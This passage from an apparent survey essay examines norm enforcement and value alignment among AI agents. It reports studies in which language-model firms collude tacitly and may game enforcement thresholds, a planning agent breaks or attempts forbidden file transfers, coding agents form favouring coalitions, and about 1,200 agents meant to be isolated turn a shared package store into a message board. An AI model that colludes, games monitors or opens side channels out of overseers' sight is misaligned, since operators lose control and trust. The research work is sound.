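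The two firms in the market are language-model agents. Both make the same two products, but each has lower costs for a different one. They can collude without communicating if each concentrates on the product it makes more cheaply. The experiment builds on a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which a product's price was 100 minus half the total output, and each firm spent 40 per unit on its cheaper product and 50 on the other. With those numbers, each firm earns about 1,444 a round if they compete and 1,800 if they divide the market fully.

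Becker's rule gives the chance of detection that each level of fine needs to deter violations. The first level takes 35 per cent of a firm's profit for the round, or 630 from a firm that earns 1,800, and deters if the chance of detection is above about 56 per cent. The second level takes 75 per cent of profit and deters if the chance is above 26 per cent. The third takes the whole profit, and the minimum chance is just under 20 per cent.

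Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this system with two others, a market with no rules and one where the agents' written instructions banned collusion. They ran each arrangement 90 times, using three models alone and in mixed pairs.

| | No rules | Written ban only | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion, on a scale from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
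| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Under the governance graph, collusion fell in all six combinations of models. The written ban lowered average collusion from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it acted in 81 of the 90 runs, so deterrence was imperfect. The firms may have changed their behavior only after being sanctioned, or they may have kept testing what the program would allow.

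A more serious problem is that the researchers measured collusion by how much firms specialised and dominated a product's market, the same two things the program punished. Two firms could satisfy both measures by each selling a little of everything at high prices. Lower profits don't rule this out, because the fines reduce profits too. The cautious rules in Alechina and colleagues' work have the same weakness. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game the thresholds.

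Every round, the firms under the governance graph also received a notice about their status and how to recover, while the written ban never changed. A version with the notices but no fines would show how much of the improvement came from the sanctions.

### When a written rule is enough

Although the written ban failed, agents do follow written rules in some cases. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), a planning agent had a restricted file and could choose between a specialist inside its organisation and a more rewarding one outside. The outside specialist could receive the file only with proper authorisation. The agent broke this rule in 46 of 384 trials when it had no instructions about the rule, in 27 of 384 when it had a short version, and in none of 384 when it had a detailed version.

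A program that checked each transfer against the file's original permissions also reduced violations to zero. This is regimentation, since the program made forbidden transfers impossible. The agent still attempted one in 51 trials, whereas it never did so under the detailed written rule. The program blocked it every time, and in 44 of those trials the agent then finished the task by a permitted route.

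The two experiments are hard to compare directly. A single planner can recognise a forbidden transfer when it is about to make one, whereas dividing a market is a pattern that two firms produce over many rounds, and each firm may see specialising in the product it makes cheaply as ordinary good business. Written rules may work better where an agent can tell in advance which of its acts would be a violation.

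### Rules that coding agents make for themselves

Researchers set the rules in all these experiments. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) looked for rules that agents develop on their own. Five coding agents each had to rebuild a program without seeing its source code, and they shared one machine for running and testing their work. Each had a private deadline, usually 25 minutes per task, and a budget of 1,000 credits. They bid for time on the machine, argued for a place in the queue, exchanged private messages and then voted on the order. Each run had up to four tasks.

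The instructions made bids the main basis for ordering the queue, but agents running recent frontier models added their own rules. For instance, one proposed settling ties by task number, and another later cited this as the established rule. Some gave up a better place in the queue to keep an earlier promise. Claude Opus 5 referred to reputation in 30 per cent of negotiation rounds and to reciprocity in 19 per cent. Older and lighter models mostly used familiar scheduling conventions, such as running the shortest job first.

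When GLM-5.3 agents could remember earlier rounds, reciprocity appeared in 18 per cent of rounds and new coalitions in 27 per cent. Both fell to zero when the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, which fits the theory of repeated games.

Some partnerships broke down late in a run and turned into bidding wars. The theory also predicts this, because a threat to stop cooperating deters less when little of the game is left. But Kumar and colleagues point out another possible cause. After each task, the agents wrote a report that encouraged them to drop any strategy that had not completed it.

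Kumar and colleagues leave to later work the question of whether agents punish those who break a deal, so it is uncertain whether these arrangements are norms. They also have not established whether the rules help agents finish more work or share the machine more fairly. Language models classified the negotiations to produce the percentages, which therefore measure how agents argued more directly than what the rules achieved.

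An operator might also object to some of these rules. Two agents that agree to take turns at the front of the queue resemble companies that collude by taking turns to win an auction. In up to 6 per cent of rounds, depending on the model, a coalition favoured a partner over another agent with a similar claim. A coalition's norm may violate the rules of the whole group.

### Agents outside the laboratory

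Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, provides the largest record of such agents interacting outside an experiment. Many of the network's agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that lets an agent work continuously on its owner's computer. According to *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), a paper on a public dataset of this activity, independent operators deploy the agents and nobody scripts their exchanges.

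An early analysis of that dataset, Manik and Wang's *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), seemed to find agents enforcing norms. It covered 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. Manik and Wang classified 18.4 per cent of the posts as encouraging action, and found that these drew a larger share of cautionary replies than other posts did. Both classifications relied on keywords, so a post containing "use" or "should" could count as encouraging action, and a reply containing "risky" could count as norm enforcement. Manik and Wang also could not tell whether any agent changed its behaviour after a warning.

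Later studies found very little evidence of such effects. *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared five Moltbook communities with similar ones on Reddit, using Reddit comments from before language models were common.

| | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that answer another comment | 6.4% | 66.3% |
| Challenges that receive any reply | 1.8% | 58.8% |
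| Challenged authors who come back | 1.2% | 40.9% |

Zhang and colleagues' keyword method was less accurate on Moltbook, but a large gap remained after they corrected for this. The few agents that did return often dealt with the criticism properly, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the platform's design. Agents there seldom see the replies to what they have written, so sanctions in those replies can seldom deter them.

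Agents hardly use the platform's other means of disapproval either. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments collected over 40 days had received a downvote. Posts that exposed passwords and other credentials stayed up with no visible response from the community.

Zerhoudi and colleagues trace this to how the agents get their instructions. Every half hour or so, an agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and carries it out, without remembering earlier visits. Agents changed their behaviour as soon as the platform limited how often they could post. Advice to vote for good posts or stay on topic had no visible effect until the platform made it a step in the checklist. The lack of enforcement on Moltbook is therefore weak evidence about what language models can do. Agents that remembered past exchanges and had instructions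 to check for replies might behave very differently.

Other cases show signs of more active enforcement. Kumar and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI that the evaluation group METR investigated. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. They invented labels such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared files, and they pressed one another to keep earlier commitments. Kumar and colleagues also cite Paglieri and colleagues (2026), who saw agents begin to audit one another and report cheating as it spread through the group. Neither case establishes that this pressure was enough to keep a rule in force.

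### Proposals without tests

Some proposals go much further than the experiments. Pierucci and colleagues envisage a network of people and AI agents that monitors and guides other agents in many settings, but the companion experiment covers only markets with two firms. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) uses the sociology of Talcott Parsons to derive a list of sixteen institutions for societies of agents across the internet. Judging from public documents, Ruan estimates that the OpenClaw ecosystem provides at most 19 per cent of the functions on a more detailed version of that list. This survey of existing institutions provides no evidence that adding the missing ones would make agents comply.

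Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest using the record of warnings and fines to train models, so that agents learn from the institution before deployment. This might reduce the number of sanctions needed later, but it might also teach agents to stay just below the thresholds, especially if training used the same measures of collusion as the enforcement program.

Ye and Steinhardt propose two ways to get agents to report more violations. A platform could require every agent to review a randomly chosen competitor from time to time, which would make it harder to leave enforcement to others. It could also pay a small bonus for each confirmed report. But an agent that earned enough from these bonuses would, like a warden who cares only about catches, do best if the violations continued.

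## Using the models to think about value alignment

Enforcement among AI agents can work perfectly and still do harm if the rules are bad. The experiments used rules from advertising standards, usage policies or competition law, and did not test whether those were the right rules. Value alignment is the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Researchers have used models of rule-governed groups to approach it in two ways. Some start with a stated value, such as equality, and search for rules that promote it. Others start with the rules a community already enforces, and argue that AI agents should learn to follow them and help enforce them as they change.

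### Scoring a rule by where it leads

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, treat a value as a set of preferences between states of the world. For any two states, a number from −1 to 1 expresses how much better or worse the second is than the first, as far as that value is concerned. A norm changes where actions lead. For instance, a 20 per cent income tax means that a payday adds 80 to someone's money instead of 100. The norm's alignment with the value is then the average preference over every step of every path that the norm allows:

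alignment = (sum of the preferences for all steps on all paths) / (total number of steps).

Suppose three households have wealth of 2, 4 and 6, and the value is equality. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same wealth. It is the sum of the differences between all pairs, counting each pair in both directions, divided by twice the mean times the square of the number of households. Here that gives 16/(2 × 4 × 9) = 0.22. If the village taxes everyone's wealth at 50 per cent and shares the money out equally, the households have 3, 4 and 5, and the coefficient falls to 8/72 = 0.11. After a second year they have 3.5, 4 and 4.5, and it falls to 0.06. If the preference for each step is the fall in the coefficient, the tax has an alignment of about 0.08, the average fall over the two years, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

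This example has only one path because the households have no choices to make. In Sierra and colleagues' example, two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma ten times, and a designer compares no tax with a rising tax and with a flat tax of one third. The players get no money back from either tax.

| | No tax | Rising tax | Flat tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 each | 3 each | 4 each |
| One defects | 9 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 6 and 0 |
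| Both defect | 3 each | 3 each | 2 each |
| Discount factor that Grim needs | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In most of the simulations, one player always made the same choice and the other chose at random. The rising tax scored best in all of these simulations under the strictest reading of equality. Under a milder reading, where a player welcomes equality only if his own gain does not fall, no tax stood out unless his opponent always defected.

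The score leaves out players' incentives, as the last row of the table shows by applying the threshold from the two-fisher game. Under the rising tax, mutual cooperation is worth no more than mutual defection, so no player with a discount factor below 1 has a reason to cooperate. A designer who chose this tax for equality would remove the incentive to cooperate. Sierra and colleagues give every step equal weight for simplicity, and suggest giving more weight to more likely steps if the designer knows the probabilities. But those probabilities depend on how players respond to the norm, which is harder to work out.

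Averages can also hide conflict. If two households each prefer the result of a tax by 0.6 and a third dislikes it by 1, the average preference is 0.07, so the tax counts as aligned with the group. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) treats different values as separate objectives, including those of different groups of agents. This can show a designer what each group would give up under different norms, but someone still has to choose which norms to adopt.

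### Searching for the best tax rules

A computer can use a score of this kind to search for good rules. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, describe four steps. The designer lists the variables that describe the society, writes norms with adjustable numbers in them, turns each value into a score, and searches for the numbers that score highest. They score only the final state of each run of the model.

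Their example has 200 agents with random starting wealth between 0 and 100. Each round, the agents pay a share of their wealth into a common fund, which grows by 5 per cent and then goes back to them. Ten of the agents always try to evade the tax. The search sets a tax rate and a share of the fund for each fifth of the population, ranked by wealth. It also sets the chance of catching an evader, up to one half, and the size of the fine.

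The equality score is 1 minus twice the Gini coefficient, so the tax on the three households would raise it from 0.56 to 0.78. The fairness score is 1 if every evader ends up in the poorest fifth and −1 if none does. A third score is the product of the two, except that it is negative when both are negative.

| What the search maximised | Equality | Fairness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting state) | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
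| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| The combined score | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| The lower of equality and fairness | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The rules chosen for equality were poor at punishing evaders. In the run that Montes and Sierra illustrate, most evaders finished as the richest members of an otherwise equal society. The rules chosen for fairness did much better on equality than the equality rules did on fairness. The search stopped as soon as a score passed 0.9, so the scores of 0.95 and 0.93 are good but may not be the highest possible.

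Montes and Sierra also use the Shapley value to calculate how much each norm contributes. This value averages a norm's effect over every order in which a designer could introduce the norms. The tax rates account for 0.50 of the 0.61 improvement in equality, and fines for only 0.01. A designer who cared only about equality could therefore drop the fines.

The agents in this model never respond to the rules, however. Evaders always evade and everyone else always pays. Suppose instead that members of the richest fifth compare average losses in a single round:

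- Under the equality rules, an honest member pays 27 per cent of her wealth. If she evades, she has a 44 per cent chance of losing 88 per cent, which averages 39 per cent. She does better to pay.
- Under the rules with the best combined score, an honest member pays 59 per cent. If she evades, she has a 31 per cent chance of losing everything, which averages 31 per cent. She does better to evade.

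By the same comparison, everyone outside the poorest fifth would do better to evade under the second set of rules. Rules that scored well with ten evaders could therefore turn 160 of the 200 agents into evaders. Montes and Sierra fixed the agents' behaviour to keep the example simple, and they expect the best rules to depend on how agents make decisions. A search for the best rules that took those decisions into account would have to predict how the agents would respond to every candidate set of rules, a problem that Bulling and Dastani showed to be hard.

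The results also depend on how the designer defines a value. The rules chosen for fairness return only 2 per cent of the fund to the poorest fifth. At least 30 of the 40 people in that fifth are honest, since there are only ten evaders in total, but the fairness score does not take them into account. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) proposes a method that would rely less on the designer. It uses people's comparisons to learn how well each option serves a value and how each person weighs the values against one another.

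### Joining a community whose rules change

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that any attempt to write human values, preferences or laws into AI systems once and for all will almost surely fail, because nobody can foresee every situation an agent will meet. Contracts cannot cover everything either, and people fill the gaps by appealing to laws and norms. Laws and norms also have gaps, so communities maintain classification institutions, such as courts, to settle new cases.

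The main example is an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. A local official urges it to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. Another supplier, who has been delivering late, offers to file a false report against the retailer's competitor or to pay money into the agent's account. Instructions about price, quality and reliability do not cover these cases. The agent has to predict how the community would classify each choice and who would react to it.

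Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell argue that such an agent needs normative compliance as well as normative competence, the skill that NormGym and the debates tested. An agent is competent to the extent that its payoff, averaged over many possible groups, comes close to that of an agent who already knows the rules. If breaking a rule is the only way to discover it, even the best newcomer falls short by the payoff it loses in doing so. Normative compliance means keeping to the rules even when nobody would punish a violation. They measure it by the number of punishable acts an agent commits beyond what is normal in the group, whether or not anyone notices. On the lake, an agent that nets on ten dark nights without getting caught is highly competent but has committed ten violations.

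A competent agent also needs something to consult. The essay proposes Model Specification Institutions, in which citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would decide what counts as acceptable conduct for AI agents. Each institution would publish standards and worked examples, and run a service that agents could query before acting. Democratic procedures would select the members, as they do for juries, so AI developers could not choose them. A retailers' association might set one up to rule on political pressure, and a state might run another to confirm whether court orders are valid.

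### Habit, incentives and reasons

The essay builds on Hadfield and Weingast's model, so it assumes that agents pursue their own interests and punish others when doing so serves them. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) reject that assumption in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. They argue that people mostly act by asking themselves what someone like them would do in their position, and that they answer by completing a familiar pattern, much as a language model continues a text.

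This account defines conventions, sanctions and norms without reference to payoffs. A convention is behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. A sanction is a social signal that makes an act less likely, and it affects everyone who hears of it. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the prime minister loses nothing, but the friend learns what prime ministers should not do. A norm is behaviour that a widespread, conventional pattern of sanctions encourages.

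The two accounts differ over whether a buyer who is about to retire would boycott a cheat. In Hadfield and Weingast's model he has no reason to, because he has no future purchases for the boycott to protect. In the theory of appropriateness he may well do it, because that is what respectable buyers do. The people who waited at a red light although nobody would punish them fit the theory of appropriateness better. But Leibo and colleagues also claim to explain every effect of incentives as pattern completion, which makes their theory hard to refute. They call it simpler than rational choice because it needs only one mechanism and no list of preferences. But that mechanism is a network already trained on a whole culture, so the information an economist would put into a utility function is in the training data instead.

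Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, agree with the essay that fixed preferences and loose written principles are not enough, but they also want agents to understand the reasons for norms. They argue that preferences mix values with addiction, fashion and social pressure. For example, someone who scrolls all evening appears to prefer scrolling to seeing friends. Loose written principles leave too much unspecified, so an assistant told only to be helpful cannot tell whether that includes giving a student the answers to a take-home exam.

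Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which represent what a value is for and how it relates to others. One existing method asks people how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A language model interviews them to get past slogans to what they would pay attention to, such as whether she can talk to someone with more experience. Participants then judge which of two values would be wiser to follow in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent considered the process and its result fair. For norms, Edelman and colleagues suggest that agents work out which rules the people affected could justify to one another. A moderator program that did this might work out why a ban on slurs should not apply to members of a minority using a slur they have reclaimed. The researchers describe the approach as still mostly theoretical.

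| | Normative competence | Appropriateness | Full-stack alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why people follow norms | To avoid punishment and keep a useful order going | Because people like them do so in such situations | Partly because they accept the reasons for them |
| How norms change | An institution reclassifies an act, and people enforce the new rule | Enough people set new precedents together | People find a rule they can justify better |
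| Whether an enforced norm can be wrong | Yes, by democratic values that its authors add to the model | The theory describes norms and offers no outside standard | Yes, if those affected could reasonably reject it |

### When the enforced rule is wrong

Punishment can hold almost any rule in place, as the example of the blue doors on the lake showed, and some of those rules are cruel. In much of the American South before 1964, a café owner who served Black and white customers together risked arrest, a boycott or violence. An AI agent running a café there could have learned the rule quickly from those sanctions and complied by turning Black customers away, which would have been wrong.

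Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell have several replies. They want agents to support a democratic order, in which the highest classification institution respects the equal worth of everyone and answers to all its members. The segregated South fails that test, since it kept most Black citizens from voting. Higher institutions can also limit lower ones. American law lets a religious group shun members who dress immodestly, but not abuse children. And an agent can understand a norm without approving of it. Their list of abilities includes distinguishing a deliberate challenge to a norm from a mistake.

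These replies help, but equal worth does not follow from the underlying model, which explains only why a set of rules is stable. The measure of compliance also counts against anyone who challenges a bad norm. An agent that served everybody at a segregated restaurant in 1960 would have been marked as violating the rules. *Full-Stack Alignment* deals with this problem more directly. Edelman and colleagues point out that a model of preferences can represent the abolition of slavery only as a change of taste, whereas a model that includes reasons can represent it as an improvement. But whether it does depends on whose reasons count, since a survey of slave owners about which values were wiser would have produced a very different result from one that included the people they enslaved.

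Constraints in general raise a related difficulty. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) distinguishes whether conduct meets a requirement from what it promotes, and notes that a limit on acceptable conduct may exclude some of the most valuable behaviour. The funeral household on the lake is a small example. Someone therefore has to evaluate the limits themselves, and a score like that of Sierra and colleagues is one way to start.

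Groups also disagree, and an agent may work for several at once. The essay gives the example of a supplier's salesman who sends emails that insult a racial group. One community would want the retailer's agent to drop the supplier, while another would consider the salesman's opinions irrelevant to business. A separate institution for each community would give the agent a clear answer within each, but not for a contract that involves both, unless the communities recognise a common authority.

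In Hadfield and Weingast's account, rules have to protect only the people whose help is needed to enforce them. If AI agents came to do most of the refusing and reporting, ordinary people would lose some of the leverage they have because their help is needed. Edelman and colleagues have a similar concern about the economy. States that live on oil revenue have often neglected their citizens, and companies that no longer need human workers might neglect people too.

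### Agents that punish too little or too much

According to the essay, agents should still take part in enforcement, because people would otherwise have less reason to comply. Suppose a supplier gains 2 by breaking a rule and loses 0.5 for each customer who leaves. If six of his ten customers would leave, he would lose 3, so he obeys. But if five of the ten, including three of those six, hand their purchasing to agents that consider only price and quality, just three customers would leave. He would then lose 1.5 and come out ahead by breaking the rule, even though nobody has changed their mind about it.

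Agents that punish readily create a different problem when they share a model, because they can all make the same mistake. If each of ten human customers independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a supplier broke a rule, the chance that three or more do so is about 1.2 per cent. If all ten instead rely on agents that run the same model and make the same mistakes, the chance is 5 per cent, and the supplier loses all ten customers at once. A shared institution that agents can query would make their answers more consistent, but its mistakes would also spread to every agent that relied on it.

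*In Search of Machine Normativity* describes experiments in which language-model agents misused punishment. In one, groups of twelve agents played a giving game and could spend resources to punish one another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet punished sparingly and did slightly better than without the option, while Gemini 1.5 Flash punished too much and lost resources. In another, researchers told agents to be both bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, nearly all of them cheated and punished the few who punished cheating. These models are old, and the second result followed an unusual instruction, but it shows that a group can reverse its norm by punishing those who enforce it.

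Large numbers of agents could also change a norm without anyone intending it. In the theory of appropriateness, a critical mass of people acting together can shift a convention, but one person cannot, because a single new precedent counts for little against all the old ones. In a 2018 experiment, Damon Centola and colleagues found that a committed minority of about a quarter of a group could overturn its convention. Thousands of copies of one model that share a habit could act like such a minority.

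### The case for written rules

The essay calls law-following AI worth pursuing but insufficient. Defenders of law-following AI have a good case for giving written law a larger role. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law even if their principals tell them to. Such agents could look up the law as it changes, so they wouldn't be tied to today's rules. Legislatures and courts are already classification institutions, with procedures for handling gaps and objections. Edelman and colleagues accept part of this, and exempt law from their criticism of plain text because law includes precedent and methods of interpretation.

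Written rules also suit what agents can do now. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, did much better in NormGym when researchers told it the rule. Outsiders can read a written rule, object to it and check an agent's conduct against it, whereas an agent's private estimate of what people would punish is much harder to inspect. A firm principle can also give an agent a reason not to join in when its neighbours enforce something cruel.

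One of the essay's cases supports the defenders. A small supplier has won a court judgment against the retailer for unpaid bills, but cannot afford to lose the retailer as a customer. An agent that followed the law would pay the supplier, while one that only predicted punishment might delay payment because it expected no consequences.

The law gives less guidance when a supplier is accused of tax evasion on social media but no court has ruled, since a retailer may usually buy from whomever it likes. Law can also be unjust, as segregation laws were. But the proposed institutions would also issue documents and rulings, so whether to write rules down is a smaller part of the dispute than who writes them, how often they change, and how much an agent should infer for itself when no rule covers a case.

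### Whether machines have norms of their own

All these proposals apply ideas about human norms to machines. *In Search of Machine Normativity*, published in November 2026, argues that the ideas may not fit. Many definitions of a norm require human abilities, such as shared intentions or beliefs about what others believe. Language models might sustain norms by other means, which a search for those abilities would miss, or they might display the abilities without having any norms. Stavros Anagnou and Christoph Salge therefore propose three tests of behaviour:

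1. Does conduct become more alike across the group?
2. Does the pattern disappear when the agents can no longer reward or punish one another? If it persists, did they maintain it that way earlier?
3. Do repeated runs under similar conditions settle on different patterns?

The third test excludes patterns that the situation forces on everyone. For example, high-frequency traders all try to trade as fast as possible, and no market settles on a slower pace.

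Apparent conformity can fail the second test. When a prompt lists the wrong answers of several imaginary participants, models often abandon a correct answer to agree with them. A person in that position might fear disapproval, but these participants exist only in the prompt and cannot react. Anagnou and Salge call this an emulated stake. The model acts as if agreement mattered because it learned from text written by people who cared about agreeing with others.

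Groups of 24 agents that earned points for choosing the same name did pass, because they agreed within each run and chose different names in different runs. A later study found that groups above a certain size that reached agreement always settled on the same word. That threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A convention in a small trial may therefore be a poor predictor of what a large population will do.

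Having something at stake matters for an agent's normative competence, because sanctions cannot guide it otherwise. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell say their framework assumes nothing about what agents are like except that they maximise something. A language model may not do even that consistently. It may apologise for a violation, promise to improve and carry on as before. The theory of appropriateness gives some reason to hope that sanctions could guide language models, since it explains people's response to sanctions by a mechanism like a language model's. But the theory uses this comparison to explain people, and it does not establish that AI agents respond as people do.

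Anagnou and Salge suggest replaying the logs of working systems with the sanctions removed. A retailer could do this with its purchasing agents by removing the complaints and lost orders that followed their violations. If the agents behaved as before, and sanctions had not shaped their conduct earlier either, their compliance would come from their training and instructions, and more complaints would be unlikely to improve their conduct.
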